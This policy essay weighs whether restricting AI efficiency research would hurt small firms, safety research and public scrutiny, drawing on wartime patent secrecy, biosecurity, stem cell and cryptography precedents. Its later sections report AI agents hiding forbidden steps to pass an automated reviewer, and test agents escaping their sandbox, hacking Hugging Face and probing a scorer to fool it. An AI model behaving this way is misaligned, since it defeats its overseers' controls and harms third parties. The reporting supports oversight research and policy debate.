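American patent law during the Second World War provides a large test of what forced secrecy does to companies. In July 1940, Congress let the Patent Office withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret for as long as disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent and, under a law passed a year later, faced up to two years in prison. Applicants had no right of appeal, though they could offer the invention to the government and ask for payment. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed during the war. It lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

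Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study the orders' effects. He found 8,475 of the secret applications in wartime records, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979, and linked them to data on nearly 2.5 million American patents. He left out the Manhattan Project because most of its patents stayed secret after 1945. For each patent holder, he calculated the share of its wartime applications in a field that the office had made secret, and checked whether the holder kept patenting in that field after the war.

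The table shows the estimated effect on a holder's chance of patenting in a field if the office had made all of the holder's wartime applications in that field secret, rather than none. Effects are in percentage points, relative to the early 1930s. If the office had made half of the applications secret, the estimated effect would be half as large.

| Patent holders | 1946–1950 | 1956–1960 |
|---|---|---|
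| All | −27.0 | −24.5 |
| Small (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | −67.0 | −40.1 |
| Large | −21.7 (not significant) | −17.9 (not significant) |
| Without a wartime research contract | −39.6 | −25.5 |
| With a wartime research contract | +11.9 (not significant) | +2.6 (not significant) |

Small holders were much more likely to leave the field, and many had not returned fifteen years after the orders ended. These estimates rest on only 181 pairs of patent holder and field, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Gross can't directly observe whether these firms stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. He thinks they cut research, because a switch to trade secrets would have shown up more strongly among large firms.

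Secrecy also held back people who would have built on the inventions. Secrecy orders delayed patents on applications from 1940 by about two and a half years, but hardly delayed those from 1945. Among holders without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, after Gross adjusted for differences between years and fields. The missing citations were mostly from inventions that followed three or four years later. The difference then faded as later inventors recovered, though many small firms did not come back.

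Secrecy orders hurt large companies too. Du Pont, the country's biggest chemical manufacturer, received more of them than any other chemical company. Gross searched its product catalogues for chemical terms that had first appeared in patents during the war. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Du Pont had many other products to sell in the meantime, unlike a small firm with one invention.

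The secrecy orders took away the reward for an invention that a firm had already made, but they did not make the firm pay for inspectors or secure premises, so the results do not measure compliance costs. A licence would impose its costs before the research began, when a small firm has less money and nothing to show investors. It might discourage small firms even more than the orders did, or less if it let them sell what they invented.

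Gross's explanation of who lost most applies better to AI. He argues that established firms, and firms that already rely more on secrecy than on patents, may gain from such rules because their rivals lose more. Both descriptions fit the leading AI companies. Some of the wartime evidence also favors restriction. New terms from secret patents rarely appeared in books until the secrecy orders ended, so the secrecy seems to have worked. The fields with the most orders grew quickly before and after the war, though Gross had no clean comparison group and could not tell how the orders affected invention as a whole.

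Government contracts seem to have protected firms from the effects of secrecy. Contractors for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the country's wartime research, could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. The office was also one of four agencies that recommended which applications to make secret. Its director, Vannevar Bush, passed on contractors' worries that foreign companies would beat them to world markets. The contractors had a customer and a way to raise concerns in government that other firms lacked, though this doesn't show that the office favoured them. Companies that now supply AI to the Pentagon would start with the same advantages under a licensing system. A regulator that wanted small laboratories to survive might have to buy research from them as well as license it.

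## Whether safety and interpretability research would suffer

Small laboratories also do a lot of the research that aims to make AI safer, and critics predict that restricting efficiency research would slow that work too. Safety researchers could miss out on the cheaper and more capable models that better algorithms would have given them to study. The efficient methods they use in their own experiments could stop improving, and they could have to spend time getting permission for work that nobody meant to stop.

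The size of each loss depends on the rules. If a ban exempted safety work completely, researchers would lose no time to paperwork but would still have no stronger models to study. If officials approved every application after six months, researchers would mainly lose time.

### How efficient methods make experiments affordable

Few safety researchers can afford to train a frontier model, so most use small models or make small changes to finished ones. Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. Pythia-70m, an open model built for research, has 70 million parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, just over 1% of the amount at which the MIRI draft would require approval.

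A laboratory that cannot run a large model can use distillation to copy one of its behaviours, such as step-by-step reasoning, into a small model that fits on a single chip. But the small model may produce the behaviour differently, so findings about it may not apply to the large one.

Low-rank fine-tuning makes it cheaper to change a finished model. Most of a layer's parameters form grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a grid *W*, whereas the low-rank method leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two much smaller grids:

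*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has only 8 columns and *A* only 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Most of the saving is in memory, because a training program stores several extra values for each number it adjusts. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. With the low-rank method, the same model takes about 14 gigabytes plus some working space.

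Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with a trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K2.5, fills 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so just holding it in memory takes 25 H100s. At 4 bits it takes seven, few enough that the MIRI draft would let a university group keep them on its own premises.

A restriction would prevent or delay successors to these methods, but the methods themselves would remain available because thousands of people already use them. How many successors it would affect depends on the wording. For example, the website version of Article VIII would cover better quantization, while the narrower November 2025 version probably would not, although it might under a strict reading of its notes.

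### What a training run costs

Some experiments require training a new model from scratch, such as tests of whether removing certain data prevents a dangerous ability. The MIRI draft allows training runs of up to 10²² FLOP without approval, which is enough to train a model of about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. An H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 7,000 hours for a run of that size, which would cost $14,000 to $21,000 at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient use of the chips, which would reduce the time to about 2,800 hours and the cost to between $5,600 and $8,400.

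If efficiency tripled every year, after three years the same result would take a twenty-seventh of the compute and cost $500 to $800. A group that could once afford one run could then afford 27. The extra runs would make the findings more reliable, because two runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can behave differently, and a researcher with one run can't tell a real effect from chance.

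A ban would cost researchers the difference between that price and the price under slower progress. If efficiency still improved by 41% a year under a ban, the run would cost $5,000 to $7,500 after three years. The loss would be much smaller if efficiency improved by only 9% a year without a ban, Tadepalli's lowest estimate, because a $14,000 run would still cost about $10,800 after three years.

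For academic groups, the rules on chips might matter as much as the rules on algorithms. The sixteen H100s that the draft allows outside monitored facilities could complete about twenty runs of 10²² FLOP a year. A university with a larger cluster would have to put it in a monitored facility and use it remotely. The draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips in such facilities, so that the chips could run models but not train them. Slowing the connections would stop safety researchers, as well as companies trying to evade the rules, from training models there.

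A halt could also make chips cheaper to rent, because companies that could no longer do large training runs would have spare capacity. If rental prices halved, researchers would save as much as they would from about seven and a half months of efficiency gains, assuming efficiency triples each year. But this saving would happen only once, whereas efficiency gains accumulate.

Cheap compute also doesn't give outsiders access to a model's internals. Companies that sell access to closed models let customers see the answers but not the parameters, so interpretability researchers outside those companies depend on open-weight models. During a halt, these researchers could keep the models they had already downloaded.

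### Whether the MIRI draft exempts safety research

The draft has no general exemption for safety, alignment or interpretability research. Article IV comes closest. It would let the coalition's technical body make exceptions to the training limits for "safety evaluations", as well as for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception could permit a supervised training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or make approval the default for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These exceptions apply only to the training limits, so they would not legalise research that Article VIII bans.

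Article VIII's exemption for specific applications would not help safety researchers much, because making a general-purpose model honest is hardly a specific application. Most of them would have to rely instead on the article restricting only work that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification. Studying the internal workings of an existing model normally does neither.

Safety researchers would still have a lot of freedom, because they could use existing models and do small training runs without approval. But Article VIII has no minimum amount of compute, so a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, which researchers could start without telling anyone, would still be illegal if it tested a Banned training method.

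The drafters have a strong reason to protect safety and interpretability research, because their plan depends on it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years. They also want the world to direct effort toward alignment research during the halt. If the restrictions slowed safety research by a quarter, a halt that would otherwise last 15 years would last 20.

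### Interpretability research that changes the model

Some interpretability researchers build new kinds of model because ordinary ones are hard to understand. Each internal unit in an ordinary transformer connects to many others and may respond to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI that lacked most of these connections.

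After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest numbers in each grid of parameters to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one number in a thousand was not zero. They gave the models 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

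The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that record to the end of the text. To check the circuits, Gao and colleagues disabled everything else in the model, and it could still do the tasks. The model did badly when they disabled only the circuits.

The work also exposed a weakness in one sparse model, which judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Results like this make interpretability useful for safety, because the researchers predicted the failure before seeing it.

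*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the method and reports that a substantial share of the remaining parameters in the sparse models it examines can be explained individually. This is not true of ordinary models, including Pythia-70m.

Regulators would have little reason to restrict this work as it stands. The sparse models are "extremely inefficient to train and deploy", and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match frontier models. Difficulties would begin if researchers tried to make the technique practical. They have not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable, and one obvious way to reach larger models is to reduce the compute needed to train them. A method that let chips skip all the multiplications by zero might make sparse models efficient enough to study at scale, but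 it might also make them competitive with ordinary models, in which case it would be efficiency research.

Rules written for other purposes could also restrict safety and interpretability research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of training data to keep models from learning to do AI research. OpenAI trained its sparse models on Python code, which would exceed that limit unless the agreement exempted small training runs.

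### Why a safety exemption is hard to draw

Methods from safety research have already made models more efficient. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that score well. This became a standard way to make models refuse harmful requests, and it also made them much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Belrose cites the technique as evidence that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable.

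Interpretability research has also contributed to more efficient designs. Researchers studying transformers had identified induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it. In 2022, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test for this ability to find out why state-space models, which need less computation to process long texts, were worse than transformers at language. The models had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text. The team designed a new layer, H3, that could do both, and it closed most of the gap with transformers.

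An exemption for interpretability would presumably cover the discovery of induction heads, but a broad ban on efficiency research would cover H3, which later drew on that discovery. An official reviewing the induction heads work could not have known how others would use it. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

An exemption for safety research could depend on the researcher's purpose. Companies would then have an incentive to describe product work as safety research, and they could often do so honestly, since a model that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell. Officials could avoid that problem by exempting only the study of existing models, but then interpretability researchers could not build models that are easier to understand.

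### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would hold back alignment research by forcing people to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Her main evidence was the period before GPT-3 (2020), when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general-purpose AI to study. They therefore produced mostly theory, and she thinks little of it was useful. She expected a similar "winter" during a pause.

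*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a recent test of her claim. The researchers had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, while the models they tried to correct were far smaller, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

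For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

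The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero, however well it did on the others. The program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Agents could not train the small model on answers from a stronger one.

For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models corrected with these methods did better than uncorrected models in almost every case.

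Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose methods, and gave each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents.

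The experiments needed little compute. At the speed assumed above, each half-hour of training took about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 150 attempts would total around 1% of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 at the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour. A well-organised group could do this kind of alignment research under a compute cap.

However, the agents depended on a model much stronger than GPT-4. If governments had frozen AI at the 2023 level, as Belrose feared, researchers would have had the small models but probably not the agents. She was therefore partly right about a pause in 2023. Her argument is weaker against a halt that begins now, because safety researchers could keep running existing models for years.

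They might not be able to do so freely, though. The same setup of agents, tests and small models might work for programming skill as well as for honesty, which would make it a system for automated capabilities research. To prevent such research, Scher proposes monitoring how people use capable models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might outlaw the agents in this study, since it covers systems that can automate AI research.

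The study produced something close to an efficiency result. In an early trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the trained model scored near the released model on the ten behaviours. Published training methods for open-weight models use a hundred to a thousand times as much data at the alignment stage. The scores don't measure alignment in general, but a company that could align its models with so little data would save money and could release them sooner.

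All ten behaviours have public tests, so the agents could make progress without human judgement. Researchers have no such tests for some of the hardest problems, such as supervising a system whose work people can't evaluate, or finding information a model has learned that doesn't appear in its answers. The study is therefore weak evidence about how alignment research in general would fare during a halt.

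Scher and colleagues are sceptical of plans to automate alignment research because early general-purpose systems may be misaligned or unable to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones to help would add to the danger. Even without a stronger model, researchers could work for years on the failures of today's models, which still lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks, and comply with carefully worded harmful requests despite their developers' efforts. But they might never encounter the failures that only a stronger model would have.

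### Waiting for approval

Researchers are most likely to face reviews if their lawful work resembles restricted work, as it does for interpretability researchers who train new kinds of model. Scher suggests that such researchers might have to register their plans before starting and submit results before publishing. Some might have to stop developing their code in public. He says that existing reviews of medical research, by ethics boards and the Food and Drug Administration, are much slower than an automated system could be.

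Chen and colleagues built a small system of that kind. Before each training run, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and decided whether the code followed the rules. Each agent averaged about thirty scored attempts in two days, so approval must have been quick. If an office of human reviewers had taken one day to approve each attempt, the search would have lasted about a month.

Fast reviews are only useful if they are accurate. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent sessions, or about 38 of them, and in some cases the agent had hidden a forbidden step so that its method would pass the automated review. They caught these cases with further monitoring, but their count excludes any they missed. A regulator using automated review would face people with far more at stake than a high score. It would probably send doubtful cases to human officials, and unfamiliar safety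 methods would often be among them.

### Research on dangerous germs

American rules on dangerous germs and toxins, which the law calls select agents, show how security reviews can affect protective research. Scientists need to handle these germs to develop vaccines and treatments, but a terrorist could use them as weapons. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, a 1996 law led to a list of select agents and to controls on transferring them between laboratories. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, Congress passed a law in 2002 that restricted who could access the germs and strengthened oversight.

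*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how rules accumulated for laboratories, which are subject to the health department's regulations, separate oversight of genetic engineering, and stricter programs at individual agencies such as the Department of Defense. *Pathogen Security* reports that the biologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman worried that such policies could hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

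In 2010, Dias and colleagues looked for signs of this harm in published papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They compared the numbers of papers, authors and collaborations before and after the 2002 law, using research on a bacterium the rules did not cover as a control. The number of papers rose, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But researchers produced far fewer papers per dollar of funding, and authors entered and left the field more often.

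The government was also spending much more on defence against biological attack, so the rise in papers does not show that the rules were harmless. The rules may not have caused the whole increase in cost either, since new laboratories take years to build and staff. Most likely, the extra money made up for the burden of the rules. A government that restricted AI research could also spend more on safety work, but if reviews doubled the cost of each result, it would have to double the budget to keep the same output.

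### Stem cell research after 2001

With stem cell research, the American government withheld money instead of adding it. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study other lines with private money. As Furman and colleagues point out, the policy also allowed the first federal funding for this field, so it was milder than a ban.

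*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect using records of scientific papers and their citations. It compared the change in American stem cell research after 2001 with changes in research that the policy did not affect, to estimate what American scientists would otherwise have produced. Actual output was 35 to 40% lower than this estimate. ITIF (2012) cited that figure as evidence for the value of federal funding.

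Part of the reason was the cost of keeping privately and federally funded work apart. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells. To work on cell lines that the policy excluded from federal funding, a scientist had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Gage said he was "limiting my effort in this field". A university group that did both restricted and unrestricted AI research might similarly need separate computers for each.

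Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered. Scientists at elite universities, who could find other money, led the recovery, together with those who could work with partners in countries that had no such limits. Smaller American laboratories without foreign partners contributed less.

An AI treaty would leave researchers fewer ways to recover than the stem cell policy did. If it banned a method everywhere, they could not continue with private money or a foreign partner. But the stem cell policy withheld funding from the very research scientists wanted to do, whereas the MIRI draft would leave most safety research legal, and governments might pay for more of it. A disruption of a year or two is still plausible while officials decide which projects to allow. It would come at the start of the halt, when Carlsmith expects each year of safety research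 to reduce the risk most.

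## Whether open scrutiny would weaken

Critics also expect a restriction on efficiency research to weaken open scrutiny, in which independent people check developers and are free to publish what they find. Outsiders can't check a method that nobody may publish. But much of their work requires access to models or information about a company's behaviour, rather than knowledge of anyone's algorithms.

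### What outsiders check and what they need

Outsiders find errors in methods, replicate claims, warn of coming capabilities, and hold developers to account. A ban on publishing algorithms would affect some of this work much more than the rest.

| Function | Published algorithms | Access to models | Disclosure of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in methods | Essential | Sometimes useful | Little use |
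| Replicating claims | Essential if the claim is about training | Essential if the claim is about a finished model | Useful, for example to learn which tests the model saw in training |
| Warning of coming capabilities | Useful | Useful once a model exists | Essential for models still in development |
| Holding developers to account | Rarely needed | Useful for checking a developer's account | Essential |

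In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that the rule put far too much of the budget into model size. The team's Chinchilla model used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and did better on most tests. The team had to know the full rule to find the error. The correction was also efficiency research, since it let every developer get more capability from the same chips. A ban would therefore stop people from correcting training methods as well as inventing them.

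Researchers at Epoch AI later tried to replicate one of the DeepMind team's three calculations. They didn't have the original data, so they read the values off a published chart. They got a different result and found the original margins of error implausibly narrow. Such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. One of the DeepMind researchers then traced the problem to a mistake in the fitting procedure. Claims about a finished model are easier to replicate, because a tester who can use the model doesn't need to know how the developer trained it.

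A few published numbers can be as useful for warnings as a published method. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it reported that the model used 37 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, anyone could calculate that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far less than GPT-4 had needed almost two years earlier. DeepSeek also described its training methods, but it could have published those two numbers alone.

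Regulators would need such figures even more if they had to keep lowering a compute cap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could estimate the rate of improvement only because developers had published results for many models. If developers stopped reporting during a ban, officials would have little public evidence of how fast the remaining research was progressing. One verification method on Scher's list, testing declared organisations' models for unexplained capability gains, would partly replace that evidence. The tests might reveal hidden research, but inspectors would learn about it before the public did, if the public learned at all.

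Outsiders can usually hold a developer to account without seeing its training method. They mainly need to know what it did, including how it tested a model, what went wrong, and how soon it told anyone.

### The precedent of cryptography

Cryptography is the main precedent for the critics' argument, because governments spent decades trying to control research on it. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key first. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

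Academics in the United States made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method equivalent to Williamson's in 1976. Two people openly agree on a large prime *p* and another number *g*. One of them picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The other picks a secret number *b* and sends the remainder for *gᵇ*. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and divides by *p* again. Both get the same remainder, the one for *gᵃᵇ*, and use it as their shared key. An eavesdropper sees both messages but can't find the key without working out *a* or *b*, which nobody knows how to do quickly if *p* is large enough. In 1977, three researchers at MIT invented RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.

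GCHQ's secrecy therefore held back the public discovery by less than four years. Once the methods were public, anyone could look for weaknesses in them, and they became the basis of secure commerce on the Internet. GCHQ had made little use of them. The rediscovery is good evidence that one agency can't keep an idea to itself while other researchers are free to look for it, but weaker evidence against a research ban, which would have applied to Diffie and Hellman too.

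American officials tried to discourage academic work on cryptography. In 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that researchers who presented papers on the subject might break arms export rules. At a conference that autumn, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers were worried about the students' legal position. In 1978, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but lifted it within months after protests. In 1981, a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The field kept growing throughout. These measures were much milder than a ban with prison sentences, so they are weak evidence of how AI researchers would respond to one.

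In 1994, a researcher outside the government, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a serious mistake in a government encryption system. The Clinton administration had proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let police decrypt them with legal authority. At the start of a call, a chip would send a 128-bit block containing the key to the call, in a form that only the authorities could read. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. Blaze noticed that the check was only 16 bits long, so one random block in 65,536 would pass it. He tried random blocks on a prototype and calculated that finding a usable fake would take about 42 minutes on average. A caller who sent one would get the chip's strong encryption, and the police would be unable to listen.

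Blaze found the flaw without seeing Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, which remained classified until 1998. He needed a working prototype and permission to publish. Five outside experts had examined Skipjack in secret in 1993 and judged it sound, but their published report covered the cipher, and the flaw was in another part of the system. Clipper therefore supports giving outsiders access more than it supports publishing every algorithm. Civil liberties groups and technology companies also strongly opposed Clipper, and the government abandoned it in 1996.

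An AI treaty could make work like Blaze's illegal. The MIRI draft restricts research that would undermine verification. If a researcher discovered how to fool the monitors on AI chips, other countries would want to know, but publishing the discovery might be a crime. Governments could set up a confidential channel for such reports, but they would then have to trust the officials who received the reports to admit that the system was faulty.

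Controls on cryptography also left weaknesses that outlasted them. The American export rules of the 1990s limited many foreign versions of software to 512-bit keys. The government dropped most of these rules in 2000, but many web servers still accepted the short keys. In 2015, researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controlled part of a network could trick a browser and a server into using them. Logjam attacked Diffie and Hellman's method. Because most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime, the researchers could do a week of calculation once and then break each connection in about a minute. The attack worked against about 7% of the secure sites among the million most visited. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes.

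The 2015 attacks show the risk of rules that force companies to sell a weaker product. A ban on efficiency research wouldn't do that, so the attacks are only a loose parallel.

### When publication helps defenders

Publishing the Logjam attack was useful because browser makers could fix the flaw and send the fix to millions of people. An efficient training method has no flaw to fix, so publishing it may do nothing but give it to more people, including those a compute cap is meant to hold back.

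Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe developed this difference into a general argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argue that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness from computer security, where disclosing a vulnerability often favours defence, and that the same shouldn't be assumed of AI research. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have found the result anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Defenders gain more if the paper helps people find an effective countermeasure that is easy to distribute. A software company can send out a patch overnight, but there is no similar fix to protect the public from convincing fake text.

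Under these conditions, the answer for efficiency research is mixed. Suppose a paper describes a method that makes training three times as efficient. Leading companies might already have it, and a small group might understand it but have few chips to use it on. Officials could also respond by cutting both the MIRI draft's cap and its limit on unmonitored chips to a third of their previous levels. The lower cap would work quickly against large training runs that inspectors already watch. The lower chip limit would take longer to enforce, because officials would have to find small clusters that people had bought legally. After three such papers, the chip limit would cover home computers, and this response would no longer be practical.

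Officials can lower the cap only if they know about the method, which is a good reason to tell them. If only a covert project discovered it, the cap would be three times too high and no one else would notice. But officials need to know only that the method exists and how much compute it saves. A developer could report this in confidence, and a reviewer could test the claim, without making the instructions public. Publishing the instructions would let many more people check the claim, but it would also let them use the method.

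Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework rather than measurements, and they wrote mainly about deliberate misuse. Supporters of restriction worry at least as much about well-meaning companies that build something they can't control, so they would count almost anyone able to use an efficiency paper as an attacker. A critic such as Castro, who doubts the danger, would expect most of the same readers to benefit. The framework is more useful to people who already agree about the danger and are deciding which papers to publish.

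### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face told the public first, on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't yet know which model was behind it.

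OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents were behind the attack either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence the next day that its agents were responsible, and it admitted this publicly on July 21.

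Hugging Face's own investigation depended on an open-weight model. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. A ban on efficiency research would not have made GLM-5.2 unavailable, though it might delay a version that smaller victims could afford to run.

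Outside investigators later corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the agents had broken in to get the test answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They feared that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, although the investigators understood that OpenAI had never put that check in place.

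The investigators could make this correction because OpenAI gave them extensive access. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

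Their access still fell short of what METR had recommended in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to run every model involved and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. At OpenAI, they could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

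The investigators' independence had other limits. The three of them had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They acknowledge that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

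Published research played a small part in the incident, and it helped both the agents and the investigators. The agents had read the paper describing the test, ExploitGym, and got their mistaken belief about the scorer from it. The test's designers had also estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, which helped METR explain why so many agents looked for ways to cheat. Neither Hugging Face nor METR credits published efficiency research with helping to detect or explain the attack.

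Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, took the incident as proof that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. The events support his view on access and disclosure, but nobody needed OpenAI's training methods to find out what its agents had done. If efficiency papers had been illegal that July, the public would probably have learned about the attack much as it did. It might have learned far less if the agents had belonged to a classified program. Hugging Face could still have reported a break-in, but the government running the program might never have admitted responsibility or let outside investigators in. The main threat to this kind of scrutiny is therefore research moving into secret programs, rather than the loss of published algorithms.

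### How much scrutiny there is to lose

Universities were losing their ability to check the most advanced AI long before anyone drafted a research ban, largely because experiments became too expensive. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and elite universities increased their presence at major AI conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. It attributes the growing gap between those companies and non-elite universities to unequal access to compute.

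*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that academic-only teams had become less common in the research that needs the most compute, especially work on large general-purpose models. The researchers expected influential models to receive less scrutiny as a result. Cheaper training would let some academics return to this work, so a ban on efficiency research would help keep them out.

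Companies also disclose little about themselves. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, such as whether they report their training data and policies for users. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may come from changes in the index. As Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, the 2025 edition was the first to update the original criteria. It also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

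The changes varied by company. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's by 14 points, but Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost six points or fewer. Wan and colleagues also found that AI21 Labs reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Open-weight developers were not always open about other matters, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a lot if it chooses to, although IBM has fewer frontier secrets to protect than OpenAI.

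The gaps affect replication as well as accountability. Companies often published test results without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader couldn't tell whether a high score came from ability or from training on the questions.

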